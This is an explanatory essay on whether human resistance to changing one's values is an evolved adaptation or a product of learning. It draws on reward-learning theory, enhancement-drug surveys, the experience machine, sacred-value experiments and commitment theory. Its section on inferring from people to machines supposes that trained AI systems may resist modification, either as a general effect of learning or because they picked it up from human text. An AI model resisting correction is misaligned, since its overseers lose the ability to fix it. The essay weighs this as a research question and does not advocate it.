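# Is Human Resistance to Value Change Evolved or Learned?

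## What is value-guarding, and why does its origin matter?

Value-guarding is any behaviour that protects a person's present values or commitments against change or abandonment. A value is something a person or system cares about for its own sake and works towards, such as a child's welfare or a religious duty. Researchers disagree about where value-guarding comes from. It may be a specific human adaptation that natural selection favoured because people who stood by their word or their group did better than people who did not. Or it may result from learning in general, in which case any creature or machine that learns to care about outcomes would tend to protect what it cares about. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems by methods that resemble some forms of human learning, and want to be able to correct those systems afterwards.

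In a simple thought experiment about value-guarding, a parent refuses a pill that would end their love for their children, even though they would feel content afterwards and regret nothing. By the parent's present values, it would be bad for the children to lose a loving parent, and the parent's later contentment would not make up for that.

People accept some changes to themselves, however. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope, who studies how people and neural networks acquire values, described a pill that makes a Python programmer better at JavaScript than at Python. Pope expects people to accept that pill but to want to remain good people. He attributes the difference partly to social feedback, since people tell one another which preferences they would like to see, and partly to reflection, since people endorse only some of their own preferences. People also travel, study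 and start families, which predictably changes what they care about. By the parent's reasoning, applied without limit, these changes would be mistakes too, because people stop serving a desire once they lose it. Every adult would have been wrong to outgrow the desires of childhood. An explanation of value-guarding therefore has to cover why people resist some changes and not others, as well as why they resist at all.

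### Four behaviours under one name

The parent's refusal is a case of active guarding, which means refusing or preventing a change because one foresees that it would alter one's values. This is cognitively demanding because the parent has to predict how the pill would change their motives and how a person with those motives would act, then judge the result by their current motives.

Keeping a commitment that requires sacrifice is different from guarding a value. A man promises his brother that he will look after the family farm, later gets a much better offer in the city, and stays. He has resisted temptation, but nobody has tried to change his values, and he might stay even if he cared less about the farm every year. Economists use the term "commitment device" for anything that makes it credible that a person will later act against their immediate interest. A contract with a penalty clause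 is one example, and a stubborn conscience might be another.

People also handle evidence in ways that protect the beliefs that mark them as members of a group, which psychologists call identity-protective cognition. For example, when a study contradicts a party's position, a lifelong member might look for flaws they would have overlooked in a study that supported it. The belief they are protecting is about facts, and they may not realize they are protecting it.

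Finally, people come to favour what they have already chosen. A student who can barely decide between two universities picks one, and some months later ranks it far above the other. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict, which is said to push them to change one or the other. A more ordinary explanation is that the student has spent those months making friends at one university and none at the other. Values can persist in this way because of how learning works, without the person foreseeing any change. This is called passive persistence.

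These behaviours may have different causes, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. An animal that keeps preferring an option it once picked has not shown that it can foresee a change in its own values. A voter who dismisses an awkward statistic may be protecting their standing among friends, which is not at stake when a parent turns down a pill in private. Much of the confusion about whether humans "naturally" resist value change comes from treating a finding about one of these behaviours as a finding about all four.

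### Reward, and what a learner comes to want

The claim that guarding is a general effect of learning rests on a particular picture of learning. A reinforcement learner is a system in which a signal shapes behaviour by strengthening whatever led to it, and the signal is the reward. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the mechanism with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The standard update rule has two lines:

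δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

Here s is the sound, s′ is the arrival of the cheese, r is the reward, and V is the mouse's forecast of the reward still to come. At first, both forecasts are zero. The cheese brings a reward of 1, so δ, the gap between what the mouse expected and what it found, is also 1, and the forecast attached to the sound rises from 0 to 1. The next time the sound comes, the forecast is correct, δ is zero and learning stops. Working systems usually multiply δ by a small learning rate, so the forecast rises over many trials. Specialists call V the value function, but it is a forecast of reward and not a value like the parent's love, which someone cares about for its own sake.

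In these equations, reward is only a quantity that changes forecasts, so they don't determine whether the mouse wants it. One mouse might want cheese while another wants the reward signal itself. The second mouse is a reward maximiser, an agent that pursues the signal and would give up everything else for it. While cheese is the only source of reward, both mice run the maze the same way. Then an experimenter installs a lever that sets off the signal without providing cheese. Pressing it is wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what normally produces it. The reward maximiser presses the lever until it starves, while the mouse that wants cheese has no reason to start.

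In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He argued that training does not usually produce such agents. His example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. The brain strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was already having it. Turner also answered the objection that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that seek it. If a learner gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things.

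Reward does become the target under some conditions. Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner pointed out that if those guarantees applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. But the guarantees require more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive.

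Turner made two concessions that weaken his argument when applied to people. He thought most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry, although he doubted that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's learning signal. In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without using a model of the world to plan. Critics reply that people do plan with such a model, so the argument does not apply to them. Turner had written in the original essay that the main lessons probably hold for planning agents too, but he gave much less support for that claim.

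De Font-Reaulx explains the refusal to wirehead differently. On his account, a reward signal is evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, much as the signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, and a person who knows its source can discount it. If he is right, people who decline to wirehead are refusing to be fooled rather than protecting their values against change. He concedes that the learner's estimates need not converge on the truth where the signal misleads systematically, as the taste of sugar does about healthy eating. Because Turner and de Font-Reaulx explain the refusal to wirehead differently, it is ambiguous evidence of value-guarding. The parent's refusal of the pill is better evidence, because the pill offers no reward signal to discount.

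### Adaptations and by-products

The opposing explanation depends on a distinction in evolutionary biology between adaptations and by-products. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because of what it does, while a by-product comes along with something else and was not selected for its own sake. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the classic warning against confusing the two. A dome that rests on rounded arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. Artists filled the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. The human chin is a biological example. Gould and Lewontin treat it as the outcome of two growth fields in the jaw, and they think it is a mistake to start by asking what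 the chin is for.

Gould and Lewontin's most relevant example is a study of mountain bluebirds, because its results could reflect either an evolved response or a learned one. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. On the first occasion, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. They were much less aggressive on the later ones. Barash concluded that selection had made males most alert to rivals when paternity was still in doubt. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the model was a fake. Barash had not run the obvious test, which was to show some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the study, with variations, on eastern bluebirds and found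 no aggression by males towards their mates at any stage. They then proposed a new adaptive story to cover both results.

It is easy to make the same mistake about value-guarding. People who keep promises gain trust, but they would gain it whether or not promise-keeping evolved because it earned trust. Biologists who take the warning seriously call a trait an adaptation only when there is evidence, beyond the usefulness of its effect, that selection shaped it for that effect.

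A trait can be both evolved and learned. Everyone in this debate accepts that the human capacity to learn is itself an adaptation. Selection might have produced guarding through learning, for instance by making other people's approval rewarding, so that each child learns to be steadfast. Guarding would then be learned by every individual but still depend on an evolved ingredient. Or guarding might have begun as a by-product of learning and grown stronger in humans once it proved useful. Whether human behaviour is informative about machines depends on whether the machines also have the ingredients that produce guarding in people.

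### The inference from people to machines

The argument from human behaviour to AI systems runs as follows.

1. People are reinforcement learners: reward signals in the brain shape what they do and what they come to care about.
2. People guard their values, and they often refuse to trade those values for pleasure.
3. So at least some reinforcement learners are not reward maximisers and resist changes to their values.
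4. Learning to care about outcomes is enough to produce this behaviour, without any further ingredient peculiar to humans.
5. So reinforcement learners in general, trained AI systems among them, need not be reward maximisers and may resist modification.

If guarding is a special human adaptation, step 4 is false. The earlier steps would still hold, since people would still be reinforcement learners that guard their values, and their existence would still prove that such learners are possible. But the argument would no longer give a reason to expect guarding from a system that lacks the adaptation. The two halves of the conclusion depend on step 4 to different degrees. Turner's argument about pizza, if it is sound, gives a reason to doubt that trained systems will be reward maximisers, however guarding arose in people. The prediction that they will resist modification depends much more on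 step 4.

Even if step 4 is false, AI systems might still resist modification, either for reasons of their own or because they learned from human text in which people resist value change.

Step 1 is open to doubt. Turner wrote only that "humans are probably RL [reinforcement learning] agents in the appropriate ways". On AXRP, Pope described human learning as mostly the prediction of sensory signals, with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement that directs the resulting abilities toward useful ends. He sees the same pattern in language models, which first learn to predict text and then get a smaller amount of reinforcement. This resemblance supports a comparison between people and language models more than it supports a claim about all reinforcement learners, because the predictive part of human learning might contribute to value-guarding.

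### The case for humans as evidence

In 2022, Turner and Pope argued for studying people to understand how minds form values. Researchers who study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, had often started from idealised mathematical agents. One well-known exercise asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and the proposed solutions involved agents with unlimited computing power. Turner and Pope observed that some people already care about diamonds, so there must be a true explanation of how a mind comes to care about them, whereas nobody knows whether the mathematical problem has a neat solution. The same reasoning applies to people who care about others, or who would refuse to press a button that directly stimulates their brain's reward system (wireheading). Turner and Pope think that genes supply fairly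 crude reward signals and that learning within a single lifetime builds the values. They allowed that humans might have special features without which quite different values would develop, and thought it important to find out whether this is so.

Pope has since gone further, arguing that the best way to give an AI system human values is to copy the process that produces them in people as closely as possible. On the AXRP podcast, he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every pixel, but someone who repaints the picture with a brush also reproduces some of the paint's texture and smell, which the photographer did not think to record. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a camera gives much finer control over the things one can measure. Pope replied that the analogy fails there because no rival method of building intelligent systems works well enough to correspond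 to the camera.

The usual reply is that selection made humans special. Empathy and loyalty spread because they benefited the creatures that had them, and AI systems have no such history. Turner and Pope thought this answered the wrong question, because it explains how a behaviour arose but not how it works. People built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds. Another version of the reply is that people grow up among others of roughly equal power and may need their help one day, so they have an incentive to support norms that protect everybody. A being that could crush all opposition would have no such incentive. Defenders of the human evidence point to parents, who hold enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and to people who campaign for animals.

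The comparison with aeroplanes answers the claim that human values have nothing to teach engineers, but it gives less support to the numbered argument above. Aircraft designers studied wings and then deliberately built them into their machines, whereas step 4 is about what appears without anyone putting it there. If guarding in people depends on an evolved concern for reputation, a developer could perhaps reproduce that concern on purpose, but there would be little reason to expect guarding in a system whose developer had not. Turner and Pope said that they were looking for the mechanism and did not want to extrapolate from the bare fact that humans turned out a certain way.

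### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several observations would favour one explanation over the other, but few would settle the question alone. An evolved concern for reputation could make people guard their values even in private, if the safest way to appear steadfast is to be steadfast. A general learner could become sensitive to an audience merely because audiences praise and blame. Differences between species are hard to interpret when the other species cannot foresee changes in its own values, since that alone would explain why it does not actively guard them. The most direct test would be a capable learner with no human ancestry and no human data. The leading AI systems are an imperfect substitute because they have learned from enormous quantities of human writing.

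| Test | Prediction if guarding is a human adaptation | Prediction if guarding follows from learning to value outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on an audience? | Stronger when partners or group members can observe it | About as strong in private, because the same outcomes are at stake |
| Does it depend on the kind of value? | Strongest for promises, loyalties and moral traits that others rely on | Strength follows how much the person cares, whatever the value is |
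| Does it depend on age? | Emerges along with the social life it serves | Emerges once a child has stable values and can foresee a change in them |
| Does it depend on species? | Active guarding absent or weak in other animals, even those with some foresight | Passive persistence widespread; active guarding wherever there is enough foresight |
| Does it depend on human ancestry? | Absent from artificial learners unless they copy people or their makers build it in | Present in any capable learner that values outcomes, even without human data |

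## How strongly do people resist changes to their values?

Researchers can't offer parents a real pill that would end their love for their children, so psychologists and philosophers have asked people about milder or imaginary offers. These include a drug that would make them more confident, a machine that would replace their life with pleasant illusions, and a peace deal that would surrender holy land. Many people say they would refuse, but how many depends heavily on how the researcher describes the offer. The participants were also answering questions, not making real choices.

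### Drugs that alter the self

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they were. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental of 19 traits, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most.

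The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that people do not want to improve the traits they identify with, and wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that few people want more empathy. Philosophy Etc's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009) disputed that reading. In the first of the four studies, participants could say that they would take a pill to get better at something, that they wished they were better but would not take a pill, or that they did not wish to be better. Only 25% of the reluctance came from people who did not wish to be better. Fear of changing who they fundamentally were accounted for 40%, and this fear correlated almost perfectly with how fundamental the trait was. On these figures, most reluctant participants objected to the pill, not the improvement.

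*What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study of 293 people in which the means also mattered. Participants read about a programme that used either a pill or a video game to increase a 13-year-old bully's empathy. They disapproved of the pill but were open to other ways of reaching the same end.

The parent's reasoning does not quite predict this pattern. Someone who values kindness and reasons as the parent does has a motive to take a kindness pill, since a kinder person would do more of what they already value. Reluctance to take it looks more like protecting the present self from change in any direction. Riis and his co-authors also found that when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no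 longer preferred to change the less fundamental ones. The drug would do the same thing under either slogan, so someone weighing only outcomes would have no reason to answer differently.

People also seem to guard their own core traits more than other people's. *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (2018) surveyed 894 people about brain stimulation. Respondents were more willing to use it to repair others than themselves, and the gap was especially clear for abilities close to a person's authentic identity. If people protected a trait such as empathy because it is good, it should not matter much whose empathy it was.

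More ordinary explanations could account for part of the reluctance. Some of Hanson's readers pointed out that asking for more empathy means admitting that one lacks it, which is more embarrassing than admitting to a poor memory. Others may see no need to change. In *Reasons for Comfort and Discomfort with Pharmacological Enhancement* (2014), Canadians and Americans each read about a person who took a pill to improve one of twelve abilities or traits. According to the abstract as Gizmodo quoted it, those who felt uncomfortable overwhelmingly said that the pill was unnecessary, and some worried about safety. A healthy student who already feels kind enough can therefore turn down a kindness pill without trying to protect their values.

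### Trading reality for pleasure

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives a person floating in a tank any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they believe it is all real. Refusing to plug in is evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel. It is weaker evidence that they resist changes to their values, because the machine need not change what they value. The person in the tank still wants to write a novel and wrongly believes they have written one.

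In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. According to the entry *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused did so without accepting the terms of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine might break down.

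Felipe De Brigard, another philosopher, reversed the question in 2010. He asked his students to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that their whole life had been a computer program and offering to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The 13% figure is often quoted as if it were the result for all versions. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still holds that this bias, along with a dislike of risk, may explain much of the refusal.

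However, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that the reversed version turns the bias in the machine's favour instead of removing it. Weijers tried to balance the two sides by asking his students to advise a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. About 55% said that Boris should choose the machine.

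In slides for a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers divided the 40-point difference between Nozick's version and Boris's into three parts. Removing distracting details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and balancing the status quo for another 12. By this estimate, status quo bias explains less than a third of the shift, though choosing for a stranger might also weaken that bias.

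| Version of the choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in a machine; real life unknown | 24 students | 54% |
| Already in a machine; real life in prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Already in a machine; real life as a rich artist | 24 students | 50% |
| Advice to Boris; machine far more pleasant | about 80 students | about 45% |
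| Advice to Boris; both lives equally pleasant | 81 online participants | 90% |
| Offer to oneself, 2018 version | 140 online participants | 58% |
| Same offer, after family and friends have entered machines | 101 online participants | 32% |

Relationships seem to matter at least as much as the status quo. In the 2018 version, 58% refused a permanent place in a machine. When the story added that all their family and friends had entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, only 32% refused. Weijers had told both groups to ignore the effects on their families and consider only what was best for themselves. Many of those who preferred reality apparently wanted the people in it, a motive similar to the parent's.

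To test whether people care about reality apart from pleasure, Rowland rewrote Boris's story so that the two lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose the real one. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* considers it a severe flaw that Rowland gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Together with De Brigard's prison version, his result suggests that most people care about reality but will give it up for enough pleasure or to escape enough misery.

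People may also object less to altered feelings than to a false world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better but leaves perception alone, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Participants in these studies turned down pleasure for the sake of other things, so they were not reward maximisers. Their choices also depended on the story, with some versions producing a majority in favour and others a majority against.

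### Offering money for a sacred value

People appear unwilling to give up some commitments for any amount of money. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American undergraduates, people became angry when asked to trade something sacred for money, yet they often found ways to compromise. Some researchers concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this idea on people with far more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students.

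All the participants opposed the compromises under discussion, but only some were what the researchers called moral absolutists, who ruled out any trade however much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and roughly four-fifths of the refugees (on the right of return). Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one student survey, for example, the basic deal gave Palestinians a state in exchange for recognising the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel. In the second version, Israel would also pay $1 billion a year for ten years. In the third, instead of paying, Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

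Participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it included the payment, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic sacrifice, in which the other side also gave up something sacred, had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, although it gave people no more confidence that the deal would bring peace. Absolutists were therefore open to some kinds of compromise, but objected to putting a price on the value.

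Scott Atran, one of the researchers, wrote for the Library of Social Science (2018) that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Largely the same team did this work, so it extends the finding to new populations but is not an independent replication.

These experiments are better evidence about commitments than about values in the strict sense. None of the deals would have changed what anyone cared about; a settler could give up land and still love it as much as before. The researchers measured anger, disgust and support for violence, not what people did when offered a real deal. Participants in a live conflict also have a reason to present themselves as impossible to buy, whatever they would accept in private.

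### Values that change anyway

People who resist being changed by a pill or a payment still change over the years, and most of them know it. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They were also willing to overpay for future chances to enjoy things they currently liked.

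The illusion matters here because people can actively guard only against changes they foresee. A woman who expects to have the same values at 50 as at 40 sees nothing to guard against, so letting her values drift does not show that she would accept the change if she saw it coming. The parent's pill differs from ordinary life partly because the parent is told its effect in advance.

Researchers dispute whether people underestimate future change. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) objected that the study relied on participants' memories of their past selves. If people exaggerate how much they used to differ, their predictions might be right. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) avoided part of this problem by using a survey that had followed 2,390 American adults through three waves. Most of them had predicted their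 future life satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) replied that this analysis had looked at average trends and missed changes in individuals, and *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) defended the original conclusion. But people can become more satisfied with their life without changing what they value, so the dispute leaves open whether they foresee changes in their values.

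People also seek out some changes to themselves. In 2015 the psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley reported two 16-week experiments in which participants who wanted more of a personality trait, such as extraversion, tended to report gaining some of it. Making specific plans helped. This fits the drug studies, in which most of the reluctance came from people who wished to be better at something but would not take a pill for it. It also gives some support to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view that people find value change normal. However, extraversion is a trait, not a value, and a person may want to become more outgoing to serve the values they already have.

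### Addiction as a test case

Addictive drugs are closer to the parent's pill than any experiment, because they are real and widely known to change what people want. Many people refuse to try heroin because they expect they would come to want it more than their work or family. This is active guarding that people do in real life, unlike an answer to a survey.

But people have other reasons to avoid heroin, which can kill them or put them in prison. Someone who feared only an overdose would refuse it without considering their future desires. The clearest evidence would come from people who turned down a safe, legal and cheap drug solely because they would want it afterwards.

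Many people do take addictive drugs. Some wrongly expect to stay in control, so their drug use doesn't show that they would welcome addiction. Others know the risk well but accept it, at least for the moment, because pain or a craving matters more to them. Foreseeing a change in their values is therefore not always enough to make people guard against it.

Addiction does not always change a person's values. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes they did not has new wants but, by their own account, still cares about the same things. Onlookers make a related distinction when they judge whether someone is still the same person. In one experiment in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants read about a man who started or stopped taking an illegal recreational drug or a prescribed medicine. They thought his identity had changed more when starting or stopping made him morally worse than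 when it made him morally better. The researchers explain this by a common belief that a person's true self is good. The same belief could explain why a slogan about enabling the self made people more willing to take a drug, since an improvement then seems to reveal who they already were.

### What people guard, and against what

People most strongly resist changes to commitments they refuse to put a price on, to close relationships, and to the moral and emotional traits they count as their true self. They resist most when a change is sudden, foreseen and imposed from outside, for example by a drug or an adversary's money. Resistance is weaker when a change seems to bring out the real self, when people work towards it themselves, or when it comes too slowly to notice. It can also give way when the alternative is bad enough. For example, most of De Brigard's students said they would stay in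 a simulated life if their real life was in a prison cell.

A stated refusal is decent evidence of what a person cares about but poor evidence of what they would do. Many people take antidepressants, although participants in the 2008 drug studies ranked mood among the traits most fundamental to the self. Those participants were young and healthy and were considering an improvement, whereas a depressed patient is trying to recover. People also refuse for a mix of reasons: they don't want to lose a value, but they also prefer the familiar, distrust the technology and don't want to admit a fault. An explanation of why people guard their values therefore doesn't have to cover all of the 84% who turned down Nozick's machine, but it should explain why the same people would resist one change to themselves and work hard to bring about another.

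## Did guarding evolve to make promises and threats believable?

Someone who would break their word if offered enough is a risky partner. If other people can tell that a person will keep a promise even when it hurts, they have more reason to lend them money, marry them or go into business with them. According to the commitment theory, people evolved emotions that make them keep promises and carry out threats even at a loss, because the benefits of being known to have such emotions outweighed the losses. This could explain some of the refusals described above, such as those of people who were angered by offers of money for holy land. It is less clear that it explains why a parent would refuse to stop loving their children.

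### How a costly disposition can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People can gain by limiting their own options, because others change their plans once they know about the limit. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could give the kidnapper material for blackmail, which would give the victim a reason to stay silent and let the kidnapper safely free them.

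Schelling's victim binds himself deliberately, as any shrewd planner could. Two other economists, Jack Hirshleifer in 1987 and Robert Frank in *Passions within Reason* (1988), proposed that evolved emotions can bind people without such planning. Frank imagined the owner of a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings by taking a thief to court. A thief can safely steal the briefcase if he knows the owner is coolly rational, but if he knows the owner is vindictive, he leaves it alone and the owner never has to go to court. Hirshleifer emphasised that anger and gratitude make a person's wants depend on how someone else has just treated them. In *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* (2001), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse brought together economists, biologists and others to ask whether selection had shaped the capacity to make, assess and keep commitments. He treated commitment as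 an explanation of cooperation separate from kinship and repeated dealings.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they split the units as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who hasn't committed to rejecting low offers accepts anything above zero, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9.

Suppose another responder finds low offers so insulting that they reject anything under 4. Proposers who can see this offer 4, because keeping 6 is better than getting nothing. The others offer 1, which the responder rejects. If q is the share of proposers who can see the commitment, the committed responder gets 4q on average and the uncommitted responder gets 1. The committed responder therefore does better when 4q is greater than 1, or when more than a quarter of proposers can see the commitment.

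The responder still loses a unit with every rejection and benefits only from getting better offers, which they accept. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen (2021) describe such behaviour as "rationally irrational" because being committed to the act can raise a person's reproductive success, even though the act itself lowers it.

Commitment of this kind need not benefit anyone else. In the ultimatum game, it only moves units from one player to the other, and Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a mafia boss who destroys businesses for underpaying him is also carrying out a commitment. If proposers can always see what a responder will accept, selection favours ever higher demands. Letting proposers choose their partners works against this, because they prefer less demanding responders. Partner choice favours commitment to promises,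 however, because people seek out partners who will repay their trust.

### The problem of mimics

A responder could do even better by faking commitment. This mimic gets 4 from proposers who see the display and accepts 1 from those who do not. The payoffs below assume that half of proposers can see the display.

| Responder | Offer from a proposer who sees a display | Result with a proposer who sees nothing | Average |
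|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted (no display) | 1 | accepts 1 | 1 |
| Committed | 4 | rejects 1, gets 0 | 2 |
| Mimic | 4 | accepts 1 | 2.5 |

A mimic earns 1 − q more than a committed responder, so mimics spread whenever some proposers cannot see the display. Offering 4 to someone who displays commitment leaves the proposer with 6 for certain. Offering 1 leaves 9 if the responder is a mimic and nothing if the commitment is real. Once fewer than a third of those displaying commitment really have it, proposers do better on average by ignoring the display and offering 1. Committed responders then get nothing, and commitment dies out.

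The theory therefore requires a signal that is hard to fake. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal stays honest if sending it is worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. For example, picking fights can be an honest sign of strength because weak fighters are more likely to get hurt. In the ultimatum game, the committed responder would do better than the mimic if a display cost the mimic more than 1 − q and cost the committed responder nothing. Frank thought emotions provide such displays because it is hard to blush or look furious at will.

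Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out a weakness in this solution, which is that however hard the signal is to fake, any mutation that made faking it easy would spread. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that mimics would prevent a population of committed responders from being stable. But a population without commitment would not be stable either, since someone whose commitment showed would do well there. They expect an endless contest between people who are committed, people who pretend to be and people trying to tell them apart.

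Experiments on whether people can tell who is trustworthy have had mixed results. Frank and his colleagues had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance, and two other teams replicated the result. However, the players could make promises while they talked, so they may have been detecting lies rather than character.

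Manson and colleagues removed that possibility by not telling 105 students about the game until they had chatted for ten minutes. Students then chose whether to keep $3 or transfer it to another student, which doubled it. They transferred it in 66% of the choices. Students predicted one another's choices no better than chance. People who watched a video of the conversation before learning about the game did slightly better, but reliably so only when judging students of the opposite sex. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish choices, including crossed arms and face touching, did not predict the students' choices.

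A person's past actions may be a better guide than their face to whether they will keep a promise. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who then decides how much to return. The economist Nick Feltovich found that investors and their partners cooperated much more when investors could see the partner's past actions, while a message from the partner made little difference. But people also benefit from a good record if they keep promises only to protect it. If commitment evolved mainly through such reputations, it would not require values that hold when a person's reputation is no longer at stake.

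### What people do in games

Real responders often reject low offers, and trustees often return money, even when they will never meet the other player again. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment explains the details of this behaviour better than rival explanations do. People reject fewer unfair offers when a computer generates them, or when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. Neither difference should matter if people reject low offers only because they dislike inequality. Both make sense if the purpose of anger is to influence people who have a choice.

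Trustees also respond to how the other player has treated them. In an experiment by the economist James Cox, they returned more to an investor who had chosen to send them money than they gave to an inactive player when the experimenter had supplied the same amounts. Promises and threats can also increase trust. In a Swedish experiment, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the 100. Investors invested more and received better offers when they could threaten to reject a low one. Letting the other player make a promise worked even better, and players kept their promises. The contrast with Feltovich's result suggests that words create trust only in some settings.

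An experiment cited by Akdeniz and van Veelen seems to count against the idea that people reject unfair offers to enforce a norm that benefits the group. Players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm that maximised the chips' total value would have given more of them to the player who valued them more, but the players' behaviour went in the opposite direction.

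They also consider whether people treat a single encounter as if it were part of a long relationship, because most of their dealings are repeated, but note that players adjust quite accurately to the chance of another round. In one experiment, responders demanded more when future proposers could see their record, but still rejected some offers when it was hidden. The extra demands were probably strategic, while those rejections look like real commitment. In another experiment, people who saw only photographs of the players taken before the game guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer.

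These results are good evidence that people have emotions that make them act against their immediate interest, but weaker evidence that those emotions were selected for making promises and threats believable. A child who is praised for standing up to bullies, or who discovers that pushovers get cheated, could learn to get angry at deliberate unfairness. Akdeniz and van Veelen set aside how commitment becomes credible and infer from people's behaviour that it evolved to be credible somehow. Gould and Lewontin warned that showing a trait is useful does not show that it evolved for that use, and this applies to anger.

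Behaviour in the ultimatum game also varies between cultures. Western students offer more and demand more than people in almost all of the 15 small-scale societies they have been compared with. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that these are mostly differences of degree, since people elsewhere also recognise an unfair offer. But differences this large suggest that learning determines at least the strength of the commitment.

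### Why other species seem to lack it

An explanation of human cooperation should also account for why other animals cooperate less. Kinship does not seem to explain the difference, because people in hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as chimpanzees or gorillas in theirs. Repeated interaction does not seem to explain it either, because many animals also deal with the same partners repeatedly. Akdeniz and van Veelen propose that humans face different problems from other animals. Humans depend on joint plans in which one person does their part today and relies on another to do theirs next month, which creates opportunities to cheat that other species rarely have.

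Commitment also depends on the partner's understanding. A tendency to get angry at unfair offers brings no benefit if the proposer cannot anticipate the anger. People are unusually good at working out what others believe and want, and language lets them make promises and tell others who broke them. Chimpanzees do not reject unfair offers as people do, which fits this account.

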